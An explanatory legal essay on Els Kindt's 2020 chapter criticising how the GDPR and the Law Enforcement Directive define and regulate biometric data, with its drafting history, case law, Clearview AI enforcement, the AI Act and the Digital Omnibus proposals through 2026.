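# Els Kindt's 2020 chapter on EU biometric data law in AI Now's "Regulating Biometrics"

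## How EU law came to define biometric data, 2004 to 2016

*A First Attempt at Regulating Biometric Data in the European Union* is a short chapter by Els Kindt, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium. The AI Now Institute, a US research institute that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence, published it on 1 September 2020 in *Regulating Biometrics*, a collection of case studies edited by Amba Kak. The chapter covers two EU laws from 2016: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs most public and private use of personal data, and Directive 2016/680, the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs police and prosecutors. Kindt argues that both laws define biometric data too narrowly, apply the same rules to uses with very different risks, and allow broad exceptions. She therefore warns other countries against copying the text uncritically.

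Kindt's 2013 book, *Privacy and Data Protection Issues of Biometric Applications*, is a comparative study of how the law handles biometric systems, published while the EU was still negotiating the GDPR. It gives two chapters to proportionality, the test that European regulators then applied to these systems, and closes with a legal model for the private sector. Her 2018 article, "Having Yes, Using No? About the New Legal Regime for Biometric Data", examines the final GDPR. The title refers to an oddity in the law that interests her. An organisation may hold people's facial images under the ordinary rules, and the special rules apply only when it uses the images to recognise someone. The 2020 chapter draws on the book for its account of proportionality and on the article for the origin of the legal definition.

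### How a biometric system works

Much of the legal argument is about when, in a series of technical steps, a picture of a face becomes "biometric data". Jasserand (2016), in *Legal Nature of Biometric Data*, explains these steps for lawyers. A sensor first captures a bodily or behavioural characteristic, for example by photographing a face or scanning a fingertip. The resulting image or recording is the sample. Software then extracts the features that help to tell one person from another, discards the rest, and produces a set of numbers called the template, which the system stores as a reference. When someone later presents a face or finger, the system captures a new sample and compares it with what it has stored.

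The comparison yields a degree of similarity, so errors are always possible. Jasserand adds that nobody has shown scientifically that every person's fingerprints are different, so the word "unique" in the later legal definition is an assumption. Computer scientists have also turned templates back into images, at least partly, which early legal writers had thought impossible. One of those writers had argued that templates were anonymous. In 2015 Cao and Jain rebuilt fingerprint images very close to the originals, though a fingerprint expert could tell they weren't real because they were too perfect.

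A system can use the comparison for verification or identification. Verification, or one-to-one comparison, checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's stored template. Identification, or one-to-many comparison, searches many stored records to find out who a person is. A camera at a stadium gate does this when it checks every arriving face against a list of banned fans.

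A false match is more likely when software compares a face with many stored templates than with one. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons, a stranger who tries to unlock one phone has a 0.01% chance of succeeding. If it compares that stranger's face with 10,000 stored templates, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

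### Passports, databases and case-by-case decisions

Kindt starts her history in 2004, when the EU required member states to store facial images and fingerprints in passports and travel documents. Large shared databases date from the same period. Eurodac holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, the Visa Information System holds data on visa applicants, and the Schengen Information System serves the countries of Europe's passport-free area. Public bodies and companies soon began using biometric technology for crowd control, workplace access and monitoring in schools.

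The EU's main data protection law, a 1995 directive, did not mention biometric data, and only a few countries, including France, had their own provisions on it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, warned in a 2005 report that biometric data should be treated as "sensitive". Such data can contain information about health and race, they identify people and make it easier to link records about them, and a fingerprint, unlike a bank card, cannot be revoked. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly complained that the European legal framework was vague because there was no generally accepted definition of biometric data.

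EU bodies were also unsure how to treat biometric data. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators, issued its first paper on biometrics in 2003 but, as Jasserand points out, did not define the term until 2007. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, called biometric data "inherently sensitive". In *Schwarz v Stadt Bochum*, a 2013 case on the validity of the passport rule, an advocate general (an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice) agreed with the Supervisor. The Court did not follow him on that point. It held that biometric data are personal data, which gave them only the ordinary protections.

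That left national data protection authorities, such as France's CNIL, to work out their own rules. They worried about central databases and about "function creep", the reuse of data for a new purpose, for instance by the police. Kindt explains why their main tool, proportionality, gave unpredictable results. Data protection law required the data to be adequate, relevant and not excessive for the stated purpose. Human rights law required more: a sufficiently clear law, a legitimate aim, and necessity in a democratic society, which means a pressing social need, relevant and sufficient reasons, and an interference proportionate to the aim. The authorities were unsure whether they had to apply both tests and how to apply the human rights test. One authority could therefore accept a fingerprint reader that another rejected, and a company had little means of knowing the outcome in advance.

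### Four years of drafting

The European Commission proposed the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive together in January 2012. Under EU procedure, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each amend a proposal. The three institutions then settle their differences in closed negotiations called trilogues.

The Commission's broad definition covered any data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics "which allow their unique identification", with facial images and fingerprint data as examples. Read literally, it covered a clear passport photograph from the moment someone took it. But the Commission attached few consequences to the label. Article 9 of its proposal listed the "special categories", especially sensitive data whose processing the law prohibits unless an exception applies. The Commission added genetic data to this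 list but left biometric data out.

The Council of the European Union narrowed the definition by inserting the words "resulting from specific technical processing". Kindt cites a Council draft of 19 December 2014 for this change. That draft does contain the words, but they already appear in an earlier draft, the Council's *Proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), dated 27 March 2013.

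The 2013 draft does not record which government asked for the phrase, but its footnotes include several countries' comments on the definition. Switzerland, which took part in the talks without being a member state, found the definition too broad even with the phrase added. Germany wanted to exempt signatures, and France asked what behaviour that allows unique identification meant. Only Slovenia leaned towards a broader definition, asking why it did not include genetic data.

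Parliament, by contrast, added biometric data to the special categories at its first reading, with no condition about purpose. According to Kindt, it also kept the broad kind of definition the Commission had proposed. Her footnotes give two dates for this reading, 13 April and 12 March 2014, and Jasserand gives 14 March. The correct date is 12 March, according to a Council of the European Union note from that month. It records a debate on 11 March and a vote the next day, when Parliament adopted all 207 amendments from its civil liberties committee.

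The Council had drafted its narrower definition of biometric data a year before Parliament voted, so the definition cannot have been a response to that vote. From early on, the Council was narrowing the category while Parliament was raising the level of protection for the data within it.

The Council of the European Union then made a smaller change. Its 2013 draft referred to data that "contributes to" unique identification. By mid-2014, a further draft used "allows or confirms" instead, wording attributed to Slovenia in a footnote. Jasserand takes "allow" to refer to identification and "confirm" to verification, and considers this an improvement on the Commission's text, which mentioned only identification.

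The trilogue kept biometric data in Article 9, as Parliament wanted, but only where they are processed "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person. Kindt dates this addition to 2016, citing the Council's formal position of 8 April. It may be somewhat earlier, since in November 2015 the Council was preparing for a trilogue on the chapter that contains Article 9. Parliament approved the GDPR and the Directive on 14 April 2016. The GDPR applied from 25 May 2018, and member states had until 6 May 2018 to write the Directive into national law.

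If Parliament's version had become law, an organisation would have needed one of the Article 9 exceptions just to keep a collection of identifiable portraits. The legislators evidently did not want that, since Recital 51 in the GDPR's explanatory preamble states that processing photographs should not "systematically" count as processing special categories of data.

### The rules that resulted

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as "personal data resulting from specific technical processing" that relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. It names facial images and fingerprint data as examples. The Law Enforcement Directive repeats the definition in Article 3(13). Neither law explains what "specific technical processing" is.

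Kindt takes the definition to exclude what she and many others call raw data, meaning photographs, voice recordings or fingerprint images from which no software has yet extracted identifying features. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues agree in *Emerging Biometric Modalities and their Use* (2022), and say the specific technical processing starts at feature extraction. In 2016, Jasserand had drawn the line at an earlier stage. For her, the raw material is the face or fingertip itself, and an image of it that is good enough for recognition can already be biometric data. The definition supports her reading by giving "facial images" as an example. Recital 51 supports Kindt's more strongly, because it brings photographs under the definition "only when processed through a specific technical means" that allows unique identification or authentication.

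Even when data meet the definition, Article 9(1) prohibits processing them only if the purpose is to identify a person uniquely. Bisztray and colleagues stress that the prohibition therefore does not cover software that sorts faces by sex or guesses at moods without trying to recognise anyone. It is less clear whether the prohibition covers verification, because Article 4(14) refers to both allowing and confirming identification, while Article 9 refers only to identifying. Jasserand thinks verification should be covered but admits some doubt, while the legal commentators Bygrave and Tosoni conclude that it is not.

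Article 9(2) then lists ten exceptions. An organisation may process the data

- with the person's explicit consent;
- to meet obligations or exercise rights under employment and social security law;
- to protect someone's vital interests when the person concerned cannot consent;
- within a political, philosophical, religious or trade-union non-profit body, for its own members and contacts;
- where the person has "manifestly made public" the data;
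- for legal claims and the work of courts;
- for reasons of "substantial public interest" on the basis of EU or national law;
- for health or social care and occupational medicine;
- for public health;
- for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics.

Most people will have encountered the consent exception, for example when a bank lets customers access their accounts by fingerprint or face. The public-interest exception has the most conditions. It requires a law that is proportionate to its aim, respects the essence of the right to data protection and provides specific safeguards.

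Article 9(4) of the GDPR lets member states keep or add further conditions for biometric data, so the rules differ from country to country. Kindt's example is the Netherlands, where national law allows biometric processing that is necessary for "authentication or security purposes". The Dutch data protection authority applied this provision strictly, and in December 2019 it fined an organisation 725,000 euros for unlawfully taking employees' fingerprints for access control. An appeal was pending when Kindt wrote.

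The Law Enforcement Directive sets different rules for police and prosecutors. Its Article 10 contains no prohibition and allows them to process biometric data to uniquely identify someone where this is "strictly necessary" and appropriate safeguards exist. In addition, a law must authorise the processing, it must protect vital interests, or the person must have manifestly made the data public. Kindt notes that an authorising law does not seem necessary in the last two cases. Because Article 10 uses the GDPR's definition of biometric data, it places no biometric-specific limit on police collecting facial images or voice recordings without yet running them through recognition software.

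Both laws also require a data protection impact assessment, a duty that goes back to the Commission's 2012 proposal. An organisation must carry one out before any processing that is likely to create a high risk, particularly with new technology. The GDPR expressly lists large-scale use of special categories of data and systematic large-scale monitoring of places open to the public. The assessment must describe the risks and show that the processing is necessary and proportionate, so the organisation now has to answer the old question of proportionality before the regulator does. CNIL's 2019 rules on biometric access control at work, for instance, require employers to make such an assessment. In some cases the organisation must also consult the supervisory authority before it starts using the system.

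## What the chapter argued in 2020

Kindt roughly follows the stages of a biometric system, from the first photograph to a camera at a stadium gate. Much of her evidence is in the footnotes, and some of it supports a weaker claim than she makes in the main text.

### Collecting and storing faces

Kindt objects that the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive treat data as biometric only after "specific technical processing", however easily the data could already identify a person. Until then, an organisation that collects facial images or voice recordings need not protect them any better than other personal data. A company or a government can therefore build a huge collection of portraits under the ordinary rules and decide years later to run recognition software on it. She compares this to the collection of Clearview AI, a US company that sells police a search engine for faces from the web.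 She also mentions the photographs that governments store when they issue identity documents.

Kindt worries most about the police later using the pictures, because the people in them may never learn of it. Article 23 of the GDPR allows laws that restrict people's right to information, for instance to protect public security, and Article 13(3) of the Directive allows similar restrictions.

Kindt points out that other definitions are broader. The international standard vocabulary for biometrics, ISO/IEC 2382-37, counts both the raw sample and the data that software derives from it as biometric data. The EU's 2017 regulation on the Entry/Exit System, a border database, defines biometric data as "fingerprint data and facial image". In 2016, Jasserand had also questioned the choice to make extra protection depend on the context of the processing.

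Kindt's main evidence comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and applies the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 8 protects private life. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of two people who had not been convicted. The government argued that fingerprints were neutral material, unintelligible to an untrained eye without another print for comparison. The Court replied that they contain unique information that allows identification "with precision in a wide range of circumstances", and that keeping them interferes with private life. In *M.K. v. France* (2013), the French authorities had kept a man's fingerprints after two book theft investigations, one ending in acquittal and the other without a prosecution. The Court unanimously found a violation.

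*Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020) is the most relevant to databases of faces. Police in Northern Ireland had photographed a man on his arrest for driving with excess alcohol and intended to keep the picture indefinitely. When the UK Supreme Court considered his case in 2014, it found that the photograph was in a standalone database that could not match faces. By the time of the European judgment, officers could upload it to a national database with facial recognition software. The Court had "no doubt" that taking and keeping the photograph was an interference, given that the police might apply such software to it. It did not require proof that they had done so. The Court admitted that the issue was "somewhat novel" in its case law, since older decisions on police photographs had gone the other way. (The sentence that Kindt puts in quotation marks differs from the wording of the paragraph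 she cites, but the substance is right.)

These cases don't quite establish Kindt's claim that capturing and storing unique human characteristics in databases interferes with private life. The Court looks at how the authorities recorded the information, what kind of record it is, how they use it and what they could learn from it. In *S. and Marper* it recalled an earlier case, *Friedl*, about anonymous photographs of people at a demonstration. The authorities there had not entered the pictures in a data-processing system or used one to try to identify anyone, and keeping the pictures did not interfere with private life. All three judgments Kindt cites also concern police records, whereas her complaint extends to companies.

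Not every interference is a violation, since a state can justify one under the human rights proportionality test. *S. and Marper* requires national law to ensure that stored data are relevant, not excessive and kept no longer than necessary, and the GDPR's ordinary rules already require this for any photograph of an identifiable person. A law can therefore leave portraits under those rules without necessarily breaching the Convention. But *Gaughran* supports Kindt on timing, because the Court was concerned about what the police could do with a stored photograph, and the GDPR's definition of biometric data does not take that into account.

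Kindt goes too far when she writes that "the risks of biometric data collection are not covered". An organisation that stores raw images needs a legal basis, must specify its purpose and may not collect more than that purpose requires. Her own footnote on proportionality refers to these general duties. Raw images lack only the heightened protection of Article 9. For example, a company can often rely on its "legitimate interests" to store portraits. Article 9 has no such exception, so if it applied, the company would usually need explicit consent. The general rule against incompatible reuse should also stop the company from turning a photo archive into a search engine for faces. That rule is weakest for public security, Kindt's main concern, because legislators can permit reuse for that purpose.

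Regulators can narrow the gap by interpretation. For example, the UK kept the GDPR's wording after it left the EU, and its regulator advises organisations that aim to identify someone that the special rules apply "from the moment you collect the biometric data" (quoted in Financier Worldwide's *Regulation of biometric data in Europe*). This would help where a club photographs its members in order to recognise them later, but not where the pictures were taken for another reason and a new owner or the police found a new use for them.

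### Verification and safer designs

Kindt also objects that Article 9 treats verification and identification alike, or at least doesn't make clear whether it does. She thinks the law should separate them because the risks differ. Identification needs a database, depends on probabilities that can produce false matches, and makes it possible to pick people out in public. Verification can be done without a database, which is why the Council of Europe and several regulators considered it less risky.

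Kindt considers it safer for a phone to store its owner's facial template in protected form and compare it with the owner's face on the device. When the owner opens a payment app this way, for instance, the bank never receives the face. She also wants the law to encourage template protection, a family of methods that produce "pseudonymous, revocable, and unlinkable biometric identifiers".

One common way to do this is to combine the features that software extracts from a finger or face with a secret or random value before storing them. The method has to be hard to reverse but still allow comparison. If a thief copies the stored result, the bank can cancel it and create a replacement from the same finger with a new value. This partly solves the problem that nobody can revoke a fingerprint. If a gym uses a different value for the same customer, nobody can link the gym's record with the bank's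 by comparing the two. Because the record needs no name, it can also serve as a pseudonym. Kindt adds that the GDPR's duty to build data protection into the design of systems makes such methods especially important.

According to Kindt, the unclear wording creates legal uncertainty for companies that want to invest in these technologies. Her worry is reasonable, since a company gains little legally from a careful one-to-one system if the system might fall under the same Article 9 rules as a camera that searches a crowd. But she names no company that held back, so any effect on investment is a guess. The uncertainty itself is better documented. In *Mapping the EU biometric data landscape*, Sumer, Menendez and colleagues, including Kindt and Jasserand, again describe the GDPR's definition as ambiguous and say it leads to diverging interpretations.

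Dutch practice treats Article 9 as prohibiting biometric authentication, without discussing whether it does. The Dutch exemption for "authentication or security purposes" makes little sense otherwise. In *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), the fingerprint decision that Kindt cites, the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wrote that a finger scanner "confirmed" the identity of employees. It applied the prohibition without asking whether the scanner was verifying or identifying them. Employees could clock in with only a finger, so the scanner presumably had to identify them by searching the stored templates. The company kept these templates in a central folder, including those of former employees. A law along the lines Kindt proposes would treat this company more harshly than a company that stored each template on the employee's own card or phone.

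### Who may use live facial recognition

Live facial recognition identifies people from camera images as they pass. Kindt finds the exceptions in Article 9(2) too general to tell whether they authorise its use. This is especially true of the exception for "substantial public interest", which does not state how specific the authorising law must be.

Kindt cites the use of facial recognition at a football stadium near Copenhagen. In *Tilladelse til behandling af biometriske data ved brug af automatisk ansigtsgenkendelse* (2019), Datatilsynet, the Danish supervisory authority, allowed the club Brøndby IF to compare arriving spectators with its list of banned fans, subject to nine conditions. The club must impose bans on objective and proportionate grounds, put up signs about the system, encrypt the data and keep the cameras off the internet. It may not store data on faces that match nobody on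 the list, and it must delete data on those that do match straight after the game.

The safeguards are detailed, but the regulator does not explain in its permission why keeping banned fans out of a football ground is a substantial public interest. The permission is based on a general clause of the Danish Data Protection Act, which requires private organisations to get the regulator's permission for such processing. Security Magazine noted in *Danish Soccer Club Will Use Facial Recognition* that Denmark had no specific law on facial recognition. The cameras scan the public area in front of the entrances.

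Biometric Update's *Danish football stadium deploys Panasonic facial recognition to improve fan safety* reports an average attendance of 14,000 and a list of up to 100 names. The club processes the faces of thousands of people to find at most a few. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons, a list of 100 would produce false matches for about 1% of visitors who are not on the list, or roughly 140 people per game. The real error rate may be much lower, but Kindt associates this kind of risk with one-to-many comparison.

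The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, was much stricter about a more modest system. It found that a company had stored fingerprint templates of 337 current and former employees, mainly to stop people from clocking in for absent colleagues. The company said that its staff had agreed and could use an electronic tag instead. The regulator saw no proof of consent and thought that employees could rarely refuse freely. Some of the company's staff had described the scan as compulsory, and anyone who objected had to talk to the director. The regulator also rejected the security argument, reasoning that a nuclear power station may need biometric access control but a repair garage does not, and that the company's work was closer to the garage's.

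In November 2020, two months after Kindt's chapter came out, the regulator's *Beslissing op bezwaar inzake boete* (2020) confirmed the infringement but reduced the fine from 725,000 euros to 50,000 euros because the pandemic had damaged the company's finances. The same decision mentions a case much closer to Brøndby's, in which a Dutch supermarket had used facial recognition to keep out shoplifters it had banned. The regulator concluded that this was not necessary for security, but only issued a warning.

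Together, the Danish and Dutch decisions are good evidence for Kindt's complaint, though she does not compare them. The Dutch rule is based on the same public-interest exception that Datatilsynet relied on. Under that one provision of EU law, a Danish football club could scan faces at the door to enforce its bans, but a Dutch supermarket could not.

The exception has limits. Datatilsynet later let Brøndby use mobile facial recognition at away matches and add people to the system from surveillance footage. In September 2025 it authorised all clubs in the Superliga, the top division, to use facial recognition in the 2025/2026 season, according to Chambers' *Sports Law 2026*. But it refused the same request for the second division, where it did not consider the technology necessary for a substantial public interest, according to Viaplay's *Superligaklubber får grønt lys til ansigtsgenkendelse*.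 Kindt's word for the exceptions, "sweeping", therefore slightly overstates this one. Her complaint about clarity is stronger, because a second-division club could hardly have predicted the refusal from the text of Article 9.

### Her alternative definition

Kindt proposes a different definition, for which she refers to her 2013 book. It has three elements.

- The data must relate, "directly or indirectly", to "unique or distinctive biological or behavioural characteristics" of human beings. The word "distinctive" avoids the unproven assumption that every fingerprint or face is unique.
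- They must be "used or fit for use by automated means". This replaces "specific technical processing", so that it is enough if software could work with the data.
- The use for which they are fit must be identification, identity verification or "verification of a claim" of living people. Kindt does not explain the last of these, but an example might be a check that someone is a season-ticket holder without finding out which one.

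Kindt's definition, like the GDPR's, appears to leave out software that only guesses at people's moods. She does not test the two definitions on examples, but three ordinary situations show where they differ.

| Situation | GDPR, as Kindt reads it | Kindt's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| An employer keeps a portrait in a staff file | Ordinary personal data | Biometric data, if software could recognise the employee from it |
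| A fingerprint template opens a door | Biometric data. Article 9 applies if the reader searches all templates, but perhaps not if it checks only one | Biometric data in both cases |
| A stadium camera checks faces against a watchlist | Biometric data once software extracts features from a face. Article 9 then applies, even to people who match nobody | Biometric data as soon as the camera records a usable face. Usable portraits on the watchlist count before any comparison |

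The GDPR and Kindt's definition differ on the staff portrait. If the employer later connects its files to a camera at the entrance, the GDPR's special rules apply from when the software starts to process the portraits. Under Kindt's definition, they could have applied from the day the employer took the pictures.

Her wording has a drawback that she does not discuss. Almost any clear portrait is fit for use by recognition software, including those in a newspaper's archive, a school's class photographs and a company's web page about its staff. If Article 9's prohibition applied to everything her wording counts as biometric data, processing any of these would require one of the ten exceptions, which Recital 51 was meant to avoid. Kindt quotes the recital but does not say how her definition would deal with this. The legal status of an unaltered picture could also change as software becomes able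 to recognise people in images that were once too poor.

That last effect is arguably what she wants. The photograph in *Gaughran* became more dangerous to its subject because police technology improved while it sat in a database. Kindt's main aim is to restrict such databases, and in a footnote she says this restriction should come first, "in addition to" a ban, with narrow exceptions, on use for identification. Her definition makes more sense if it triggers two separate sets of rules, one for storage and one for identification. A newspaper could then keep its archive under the storage rules, and the ban would matter only if the newspaper tried to identify people.

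Kindt does not say, however, what the storage rules would require or how a picture archive differs from a database of faces. The European Court's attention to context suggests that the rules could depend on whether the pictures have names attached, how long the holder keeps them and whether anyone can search them with recognition software, but this answer is not in her chapter. Without some limit like this, her definition is too broad to use for the prohibition in Article 9, although it could work well as the starting point for rules on databases.

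### What she wanted legislators to do

Kindt recommends that protection begin when an organisation collects the data and that the law restrict any storage of biometric data in databases. The law should state clearly which kinds of identification are forbidden or undesirable, with exceptions only under strict legal conditions, and allow verification under precise conditions. She asks for more exact laws on how the police collect and use such data, and for a strict reading of necessity and proportionality in those cases. She does not expect impact assessments to make up for gaps in the law, because organisations have found them very difficult to carry out since the GDPR took effect.

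Kindt suggests bans or moratoria for the riskiest uses. Her main example is live facial recognition. She was writing during the Covid-19 pandemic and thought authorities might be tempted to use it to enforce restrictions on movement. She does not want to leave the decision to case-by-case assessment where the technology affects the essence of a right such as peaceful assembly. In February 2020, the European Commission had opened a debate on possible new rules for remote biometric identification.

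Her ban would have an exception for uses that are "strictly necessary and proportionate for substantial public interests described in law". This reuses "substantial public interest", the phrase she criticises in the GDPR, and someone would still have to judge whether a use is proportionate. But because the interests must be "described in law", a parliament would have to decide in advance which ones justify the cameras. A general clause like the one behind the Brøndby permission would presumably not be enough.

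## What happened to the three complaints, 2021 to 2026

### Scraped photographs and police records

Kindt's 2020 chapter used Clearview AI as an example of what a large collection of portraits can become. The company computes a template from each face it copies from the web, and police officers search these templates with a picture of someone they want to identify. Matthias Marx, a computer scientist in Hamburg, complained that Clearview held data on his face. In January 2021, less than five months after the chapter appeared, the city's data protection authority moved to make the company delete his template, which it regarded as biometric data processed in breach of Article 9. It did not demand that Clearview delete the photographs, so the company could in principle have computed the template again. The authority therefore treated photographs and templates differently, much as Kindt had said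 the law did.

Four other authorities, in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands, examined Clearview's whole business and fined the company, as Kindt recounts in *EU biometric data regulation* (2025). The Italian and Greek regulators each fined it 20 million euros in 2022. They found that Clearview had no legal basis under Article 6, which applies to all personal data, and that it had broken the Article 9 prohibition. The Dutch regulator found the same two infringements in 2024 and fined Clearview 30.5 million euros. It objected to the photographs as well as the templates, but considered the templates more serious.

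France's CNIL relied on Article 6, not Article 9, when it fined Clearview 20 million euros in October 2022. It reasoned that people who put a photograph online do not expect a company to feed it into a search engine for the police, so Clearview could not justify the processing by its own commercial interests. This counts against Kindt's statement that the law does not cover the risks of collection, because the ordinary rules were enough. But Clearview had already made its templates and was selling searches when the regulators stepped in, so none of them had to decide what the law requires of a company that only stores portraits and might search them one day.

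The fines have also had limited effect. Clearview maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it. In 2023, CNIL added a penalty of 5.2 million euros because the company had not complied with the first decision.

Kindt worried more about the police, and the EU's Court of Justice has since tightened the rules for them in three Bulgarian cases under the Law Enforcement Directive. In the first, C-205/21 (January 2023), a suspect in a tax fraud investigation refused to let the police take photographs, fingerprints and a DNA sample. Bulgarian law provided for collecting these from everyone accused of an intentional offence that the state prosecutes. The Court held that the Directive prohibits such systematic collection unless the law requires the police to verify and demonstrate that it is strictly necessary for a specific objective and that a less intrusive measure would not achieve that objective.

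The second case, C-118/22 (January 2024), was about how long the police may keep the data. A man convicted of giving false testimony had been legally rehabilitated, but Bulgarian law kept his data in the police record until his death. The Court ruled that the authorities must periodically review whether they still need such data, and that the person must be able to have the data erased once they are no longer needed. The third case, C-80/23 (November 2024), returned to the tax fraud suspect. The Bulgarian court asked whether it could assess strict necessity itself when the police asked it to order the collection by force. The Court of Justice answered that the police must make the assessment, and that a judge's later check cannot replace it.

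These rulings weaken part of Kindt's first complaint. She had read the Directive as placing no biometric-specific limit on police who collect facial images without running them through recognition software. The Court applied the Directive's strict rule for biometric data to the taking of photographs and fingerprints, regardless of whether software had already extracted a template. *AI Act’s ripple effect on biometric data* (Sumer, Menéndez González and colleagues, 2024), a chapter that Kindt co-wrote, argues for the same result on the grounds that the Directive has no counterpart to GDPR Recital 51, which keeps ordinary photographs out of the special categories, and that automated police systems commonly work with images. However, the Bulgarian police were taking pictures of suspects for a police record. The Court did not rule on photographs that police obtain from a passport office or a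 company, the route Kindt feared most.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, then added a ban aimed at Clearview's method. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) has prohibited AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or surveillance footage. (Kindt's 2025 article cites this ban as 5(1)(d), which bans predicting crime from a person's profile.) The ban applies to companies that sell such systems and to anyone who uses them, including the police. Violations carry fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

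As worded, the ban takes effect when someone gathers the pictures, before software turns them into templates. This is the closest EU law has come to Kindt's demand that protection begin at collection, but the ban covers only scraping. It does not apply to a government that stores the portraits from its identity cards or to a gym that photographs its members. It also leaves out voice recordings.

For everything else, the AI Act defines biometric data separately in Article 3(34). As Kindt points out, the legislators removed the GDPR's requirement that the data "allow or confirm" someone's unique identification. They did so because the Act also regulates software that infers people's emotions or sorts them into categories, often without identifying anyone. A program that estimates from a caller's voice whether she is angry can therefore be using biometric data under the AI Act even if it cannot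 identify her.

The legislators removed the part of the GDPR's definition that had excluded mood-guessing software, but they kept the words "resulting from specific technical processing", which Kindt had criticised in 2020. According to a recital, readers should also interpret the new definition in the light of the GDPR's, which makes it less clear how far the two differ. Sumer and colleagues doubted that the AI Act would bring order to the subject. They added that the rules for the Schengen Information System, the shared police and border database, treat photographs as biometric data without any further condition, so EU law now has at least three answers to when a picture of a face becomes biometric data.

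### Verification

According to Sumer and colleagues, Kindt's 2018 article concluded that the Article 9 prohibition does not cover verification. The European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators that replaced the Article 29 Working Party, took the opposite view in its Guidelines 05/2022, finalised in April 2023. The guidelines treat both verification and identification as processing of special categories of data. They concern police use of facial recognition and do not bind courts, but Spain's data protection authority soon applied the same view under the GDPR.

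For companies, this removed some of the uncertainty that Kindt had complained about, though not in the way she had hoped. An employer now needs an Article 9 exception whether its door reader compares a finger with the template on the employee's own card or searches a central database. Regulators can still consider the difference when they judge proportionality. In a May 2024 opinion on facial recognition at airports, the Board accepted in principle two designs that leave the passenger in control. In one, the passenger keeps the template on her own device, and in the other, the airport stores it in encrypted form and only the passenger has the key. The Board rejected central storage without such control. This is very close to Kindt's preference for local storage, but the Board relied on the general duties of security and careful design, and Article 9 did not change.

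The EU passed up a chance to write conditions for verification into law when it created the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app in which people can store official documents and prove who they are. The European Parliament's industry committee wanted to let people use the wallet without biometrics and to ban storing their biometric data without explicit consent. Sumer and colleagues report that these provisions are missing from the text Parliament adopted. That text mentions biometrics only indirectly, through "inherence", the term for proving identity by something the user is rather than something the user knows or owns.

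The AI Act does separate identification from verification. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes remote biometric identification but excludes systems used only for verification. Face unlocking on a phone is therefore not subject to the heavy duties for high-risk systems. Kindt notes that the GDPR remains the main law for such systems, so their makers still have to deal with Article 9.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change Article 9 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* explains that the proposal would add an exception for biometric verification that stays under the person's sole control. The exception would clearly cover a phone that compares its owner's face with a template stored on the device, but not a gym that keeps its members' templates on its own server and can read them.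 The employee's card is harder to classify, because the employee controls the template but the employer controls the reader.

The proposal would do much of what Kindt asked for in 2020. It would give companies a legal reason to choose a one-to-one system without a central database, because they would no longer need consent or a specific national law to run it. The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who objected to other parts of the package, supported this part in their joint opinion of 10 February 2026, according to the presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

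National governments in the Council accepted the idea but narrowed it. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a revised text from Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, allowed the use of biometrics for verification only where necessary and proportionate, and with safeguards. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm NautaDutilh, describes the Council's text of June 2026, which kept the exception and defined the permitted use more closely in a recital. Organisations would be expected to prefer a method without biometrics where it works equally well, so an office that could use key cards just as easily would have to explain why it wants to use face recognition.

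The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (ST 14756/26). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to change. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, though the German objections he describes were about cookies and the lack of an impact study. The June text included the verification exception, but that alone does not show that the October text kept it.

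Parliament has not yet agreed on a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). By October, members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy, according to *Ranking* (2026) by the campaign group noyb. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the three institutions start negotiating a final text. As of December 2026, Article 9 still has the wording that Kindt criticised.

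### Live facial recognition

Kindt returned to the subject in February 2021 with *Transparency and Accountability Mechanisms for Facial Recognition*, a policy brief for the German Marshall Fund, a US research organisation. Kindt (2021) looks at what governments could do before specific legislation arrives. She discusses impact assessments, technical standards and certification, but is not very confident in any of them. The GDPR's requirements for assessments are abstract, and some organisations treat them as a formality. Most standards are voluntary, and nobody had set up a certification scheme for facial recognition. She recommends that teams of technical, legal and ethical experts draw up a catalogue of uses and their risks, so that a football club or a police force would not have to start from nothing.

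Kindt is interested in standards partly because errors affect some groups more than others. She cites a 2019 study in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested algorithms from almost 100 sellers. On photographs from around the world, false matches were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans. Algorithms developed in China did better with East Asian faces, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem. Some visitors at a stadium gate could therefore face a much higher risk of error than the average rate suggests.

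The brief is milder than the 2020 chapter on a ban. For police investigations, Kindt suggests independent review and prior authorisation in legally defined cases, which would "address specific concerns" and still permit useful applications. She says private users should also stay within legal limits, but does not specify them.

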